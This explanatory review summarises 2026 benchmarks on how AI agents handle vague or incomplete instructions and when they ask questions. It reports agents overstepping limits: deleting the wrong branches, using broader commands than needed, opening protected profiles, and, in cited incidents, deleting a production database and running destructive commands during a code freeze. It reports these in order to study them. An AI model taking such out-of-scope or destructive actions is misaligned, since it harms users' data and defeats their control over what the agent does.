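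One task is to delete stale branches from a code repository. A branch is a separate line of work on a program, and a stale one is no longer in use. Suppose the repository has a finished branch called "login-old", a branch called "search-old" with a colleague's unsaved work, and a protected branch for releases. A full instruction might be "Delete the branch login-old from the test repository". A vague one might be "We're about to go live, so deal with the old one". In both cases, the agent should delete only login-old. (The branch names and wording are illustrations that follow the benchmark's definitions.)

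A program compares the repository before and after the attempt. If the agent deletes search-old, it has acted on the wrong target. If it deletes every branch with "old" in its name, it has also exceeded the task's scope. Even deleting only login-old can count as exceeding the scope if the agent uses a more destructive command than it needs. A run is a safe success only if the agent makes the right change and no other. An agent that stops to ask which branch the user means does no damage but isn't counted as a safe success, so the team recorded questions separately.

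### Which gaps led to which errors

Ji and colleagues ran five combinations of harness and model without requiring anyone to approve the commands. The table gives shares of all runs, and a single run can have both kinds of error.

| Harness and model | Safe success | Wrong target | Beyond scope | Either error | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 15.8% | 26.0% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
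| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 20.3% | 31.0% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 31.8% | 44.4% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 13.1% | 24.9% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 24.3% | 31.4% | 32.6% | 31.8% |

DeepSeek-v4 had both the most safe successes and the most errors, because it acted in 83% of runs and hardly ever asked. A benchmark that counted only completed tasks would rank it first. Of the runs in which the agent acted, between 55.8% and 67.8% had at least one error.

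The next table compares the clearest instructions with the vaguest, and the lowest possible damage with the highest, for all five combinations together. The last three columns cover only the runs in which the agent acted.

| What varied | Agent acted | Safe success | Wrong target | Beyond scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, clearest to vaguest | 70.9% to 59.5% | 67.9% to 8.6% | 9.6% to 75.1% | 31.4% to 87.0% |
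| Intent, clearest to vaguest | 72.3% to 58.5% | 50.9% to 29.4% | 31.9% to 50.4% | 47.3% to 66.3% |
| Possible damage, low to high | 65.5% to 64.0% | 42.4% to 43.0% | 37.3% to 37.6% | 54.9% to 54.3% |

An unclear target did by far the most harm. At the vaguest level, the words fit several objects, so an agent that acts can only be right by luck, and the 8.6% does not measure skill. The 59.5% is more worrying because it shows that agents usually went ahead anyway.

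The possible harm made almost no difference to whether the agents acted, so Ji and colleagues conclude that agents don't become more careful when a command could do more harm. The test is fairly weak because it compares only two levels of possible harm and changes only the wording between them. An agent that inspected its surroundings may have found nothing more dangerous at the higher level than at the lower one.

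Agents asked questions more often as the target became less clear, but not reliably as the intent became vaguer. With Claude Code and Haiku 4.5, the share of runs with a question rose from 30.2% to 63.1% over the first three levels of intent, then fell to 49.6% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent an obvious question, such as which of three branches to delete, whereas a vague purpose leaves it with nothing specific to ask. The harness also made a difference, with Codex-5.1-mini asking three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode.

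### What a chance to ask restores

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether answers to agents' questions help, which UnderspecBench doesn't show. They gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user and took long tasks from three existing benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which requires agents to combine online tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work; and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of repairs to real software. A language model marked the details in each instruction that seemed important and hard to guess, such as the location of a file or the definition of a "top" customer. The team deleted one or two of these details and had agents attempt the resulting tasks. They discarded versions that had become different, valid tasks and selected 285 of the rest.

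The simulated user had the original instruction but answered only questions about the deleted details. The table shows the share of tasks that two of the models completed at least once in three attempts.

| Benchmark and model | Full instruction | Details removed | Details removed, could ask | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
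| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 | 61.5% | 33.8% | 40.3% | 87% |
| TheAgentCompany, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.8% | 29.4% | 35.3% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |

The drop from the first column to the second is a poor guide to ordinary requests, because the team chose the mix of cases. In half of the MCP-Atlas versions, the agents had failed every trial without the missing detail. The gain from asking is more informative. On MCP-Atlas, asking recovered more than half of the loss for both models. Poor questions may explain some of the remaining failures, since Pu and colleagues found that agents often combined several questions into one or asked about the wrong thing. On SWE-Bench Pro, Sonnet seldom asked and gained nothing, while GPT-5.2 asked in most attempts and gained 22 points.

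Pu and colleagues also report that a vague phrase can be worse than leaving the detail out entirely. An agent told to use "the file" may confidently pick one, but it is more likely to detect that something is missing if the instruction mentions no file at all.

### When an answer comes too late

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent preparing a quarterly report that spends 30 actions on the wrong table before it discovers that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. A question at the second step would have saved that work.

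They express the idea as a bound. Let $V_d(t)$ be how much the agent gains from learning detail $d$ at time $t$, and let $C_d(t)$ be the share of its actions so far that depended on that detail. If those actions can't be undone, then

$$V_d(t) \le V_d(0)\,(1 - C_d(t)).$$

Suppose an answer at the start would raise the success rate by 40 percentage points. Once three-quarters of the agent's actions depend on the missing detail, an answer can add at most 10 points.

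To measure the effect, the researchers took 84 of the LHAW tasks, switched off the agent's tool for asking questions, and inserted a message with the missing detail at a chosen point. They set this point as a percentage of the number of actions the agent needed with full instructions. A task again counts as a success if the agent completes it in at least one of three attempts.

| Benchmark and missing detail | No answer | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% |
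|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% |

Here the "goal" is what the agent should produce, and the "input" is the data or file it should use. On MCP-Atlas, an answer about the goal had lost most of its value by the time the agent was 30% of the way through the task. An answer about the input was less valuable at the start, but its value declined more slowly.

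On SWE-Bench Pro, even an answer that came 90% of the way through raised success considerably, which contradicts the abstract's claim that an answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. An agent can often revise a software repair, so its early actions may restrict later changes less. Some of these tasks also needed only one action, so all five answers arrived at the same moment. The groups were also small, with 18 combinations of task and model for goals on MCP-Atlas.

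The researchers then let three models ask questions freely in 300 sessions of office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, at about the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asks at the best time. However, their estimate of the best time to ask about goals comes mainly from MCP-Atlas. These sessions used TheAgentCompany, where answers about the goal made no measurable difference at any point.

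### How often do agents notice a gap?

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 and two versions of DeepSeek V4, in four harnesses. It used one complete and six incomplete versions of each of 48 tasks. In the incomplete versions, the goal, the context or the limits on what the agent may do were ambiguous or missing. The complete version of one task, for example, asks for an exact count of the lines in a file. The version with an ambiguous goal asks for a suitable summary, and the version with a missing goal names the file but doesn't say what to produce.

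AM-Bench checks separately whether the agent completed the intended task and whether it stayed within the intended limits. Both checks use the complete instruction, including anything the agent wasn't told. The last column estimates what the success rate would have been if somebody had answered the agents' questions. The estimate replaces each run in which the agent asked a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete instruction.

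| Instruction | Completed | Within limits | Both | Both, with questions answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | not applicable |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous limits | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
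| Missing limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When instructions were incomplete, agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs in the NullClaw harness, but in only 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. None of them got a reply, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask usually failed the task. Codex's observed success rate was 2.3 points higher than NullClaw's, but NullClaw would be an estimated 6.4 points ahead if the agents' questions had been answered.

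The estimated gain was much larger when the goal was missing than when it was ambiguous. This fits the observation in *LHAW* that agents notice missing information more easily than vague wording.

Agents that do research and write long reports also tend to overlook gaps. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected 203 cases in which junior researchers had reworded a question after an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 of them, the final question included information missing from the first, most often the scope, such as a period or a group of patients. The team removed the same kinds of information from questions in three benchmarks, then gave the questions to three research agents. The table shows results for the questions with all such information removed, and each range spans the three benchmarks.

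| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption and went on | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

Scores for how well the reports answered the original question fell by 26% to 65%, but the cited sources supported the reports' claims about as often as before. Checking the references would therefore not reveal that a report had answered a different question from the one the reader had in mind.

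Stating an assumption didn't improve the reports. In three of four comparisons, scores fell further when the agent stated an assumption than when it didn't notice the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest this may be because agents mainly notice the more serious gaps. Stating an assumption could still help the user spot and correct it later, but the experiment ended with the first report, so it didn't test this.

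### Unclear limits and clear ones

When an agent does something its user would have forbidden, it may have guessed wrongly about an unclear limit or crossed a clear one. AM-Bench helps to separate these two cases. Agents stayed within the limits in 98.7% of runs when complete instructions stated them, in 46.6% when the limits were ambiguous, and in 4.7% when they were missing.

In one scheduling task, agents have tools that can read protected profiles. The ambiguous version forbids clearly secret material but describes these tools as resources for submitting the schedule. An agent that opens a profile has misjudged where the limit lies. The version with missing limits omits the prohibition. Calling an agent disobedient in that version would be misleading because nobody gave it the rule, and the 4.7% means only that agents rarely follow such rules by chance.

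Agents seldom asked about missing limits, probably because a missing limit, unlike a missing goal, didn't stop them from finishing the job. Leaving out a prohibition makes the work easier, and agents finished slightly more often when limits were missing than when the instructions were complete. As with the checker that accepted "config", a test that checked only whether they finished would have missed the problem.

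UnderspecBench separates the two failures less well. Even when the instruction named the exact target, agents exceeded the scope in 31.4% of the runs where they acted. Some of these agents may have ignored a clear instruction, while others may have used a broader command than necessary without being told not to.

The distinction also applies to real accidents. Ji and colleagues describe the PocketOS case of 2026, in which a user wanted an agent to work on a test system, but the instruction didn't limit the agent to it, and the agent reportedly deleted the company's production database. A more precise instruction might have prevented this. They also cite a 2025 case in which an agent from the company Replit reportedly ran unauthorised destructive commands during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system. If the agent had been told about the freeze, a more detailed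 request would probably not have helped, but a block outside the agent's control might have. Ji and colleagues propose that the operating system intercept destructive commands and require confirmation.

AM-Bench's 98.7% is not a general estimate of how often agents respect clear limits, because agents could finish its complete tasks without breaking any rule and so had little to gain by breaking one.

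### When guessing is the better choice

An agent that asked about every omission would be tiresome to use. Pu and colleagues list three drawbacks of asking questions: they interrupt the user, they stop the work until the user answers, and too many of them make users lose trust in the agent. Users may also stop paying attention. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that people approve 93% of the permission requests from Claude Code.

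Many omissions are harmless. Agents had reliably solved 35 of the 100 selected SWE-Bench Pro tasks without the missing detail. Wen and colleagues removed "moderate-to-severe" from a question about how the drug methotrexate works in moderate-to-severe eczema, and the report still covered severe cases and kept its perfect score. But when they removed the words about tonsil surgery from a question about treating bleeding after that surgery, the report drifted to bleeding from the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

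The choice can be put as a simple comparison. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent's best guess is right, $\ell$ the cost of a wrong guess and $c$ the cost of a question. If the answer would settle the matter, asking is better when

$$c < (1-p)\,\ell.$$

Suppose a question takes the user five minutes to answer. If an agent is 60% sure which date format the user wants, and a wrong format takes two minutes to fix, guessing loses 0.8 minutes on average, so the agent should guess. If it is 95% sure which branch to delete, but the wrong branch holds the only copy of two days' work (960 minutes), guessing loses 48 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. The right choice therefore depends partly on the possible damage, which the agents in UnderspecBench hardly reacted to.

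Agents can, to some extent, limit their questions when a user doesn't want to be interrupted. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to answer questions or that he was a busy executive who should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. Across 300 attempts, the agent asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second. Asking 124 questions raised its average score for partial progress from 39.3% to 56.0%, and asking 266 raised it another 8.9 points. So the agent dropped many of its less useful questions for the busy user, but also some that would have helped.

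### Training an agent to judge its questions

The comparison requires an estimate of how much an answer would help this particular agent. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network, the controller, to predict this.

One example is an agent choosing between two flights with the same airline but different arrival times. Asking which airline the user prefers tells the agent something about him but doesn't help it choose, whereas asking when he has to arrive can settle the choice. Some robots pick the question with the largest expected drop in entropy. If the entropy covers all of the user's preferences, that rule could favour the airline question.

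CLEAT therefore measures the value of a question by its effect on the result. For a conversation $h$ and a missing detail $z$, the value is

$$g_\pi(h,z) = Q^\pi(h,z) - V^\pi(h).$$

$Q^\pi(h,z)$ is the agent's average score if it asks about $z$ now and then continues as usual. $V^\pi(h)$ is its average score if it just continues as usual, including the effect of any questions it would have asked later.

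In a simulation, the program can return to the same point in a conversation, with the user's hidden wishes unchanged, and continue several times with and without a question. If the agent's average score is 0.9 after asking about the arrival time and 0.6 without asking, the question adds 0.3. If the agent also averages 0.6 after asking about the airline, that question adds nothing. If training later teaches the agent to ask about arrival times without prompting, its score without the controller's question rises to 0.9, and the controller's question no longer adds anything. The controller therefore needs new measurements as the agent improves.

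The same attempts train both networks. The controller learns to predict the measured differences. Reinforcement learning trains the agent's policy by comparing each attempt's score with the average score without the extra question. When the system runs, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero. Otherwise the agent continues without asking.

With Qwen3-4B, a small language model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten tests. On travel planning it scored 63.7%, compared with 26.7% for the untrained model and 50.5% for the best alternative method. On IN3, which tests whether an agent asks about incomplete instructions and proceeds with complete ones, it was right 84.0% of the time, compared with 65.7% for the untrained model and 77.5% for the best alternative. Some other margins were tiny. On telecom customer service, for example,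 CLEAT scored 24.9% and the best alternative 24.2%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

Much of the improvement was in the agent itself, which still scored 59.5% on travel planning without the controller at run time. When the researchers stopped updating the controller early in training, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points on the six tests they examined. Results were also worse on all six when they chose practice questions by the information the questions would reveal instead of by their effect on the score.

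CLEAT correctly answered 48.4% of requests with missing information but resolved every missing point in only 34.9% of them, so it must have guessed for some of its correct answers.

These experiments used only simulated users, and a real user can't return to the same moment several times with the same wishes. The score penalizes questions only where the benchmark specifies a penalty. Otherwise, the controller will ask whenever it predicts any gain, even one too small to justify interrupting a busy user.
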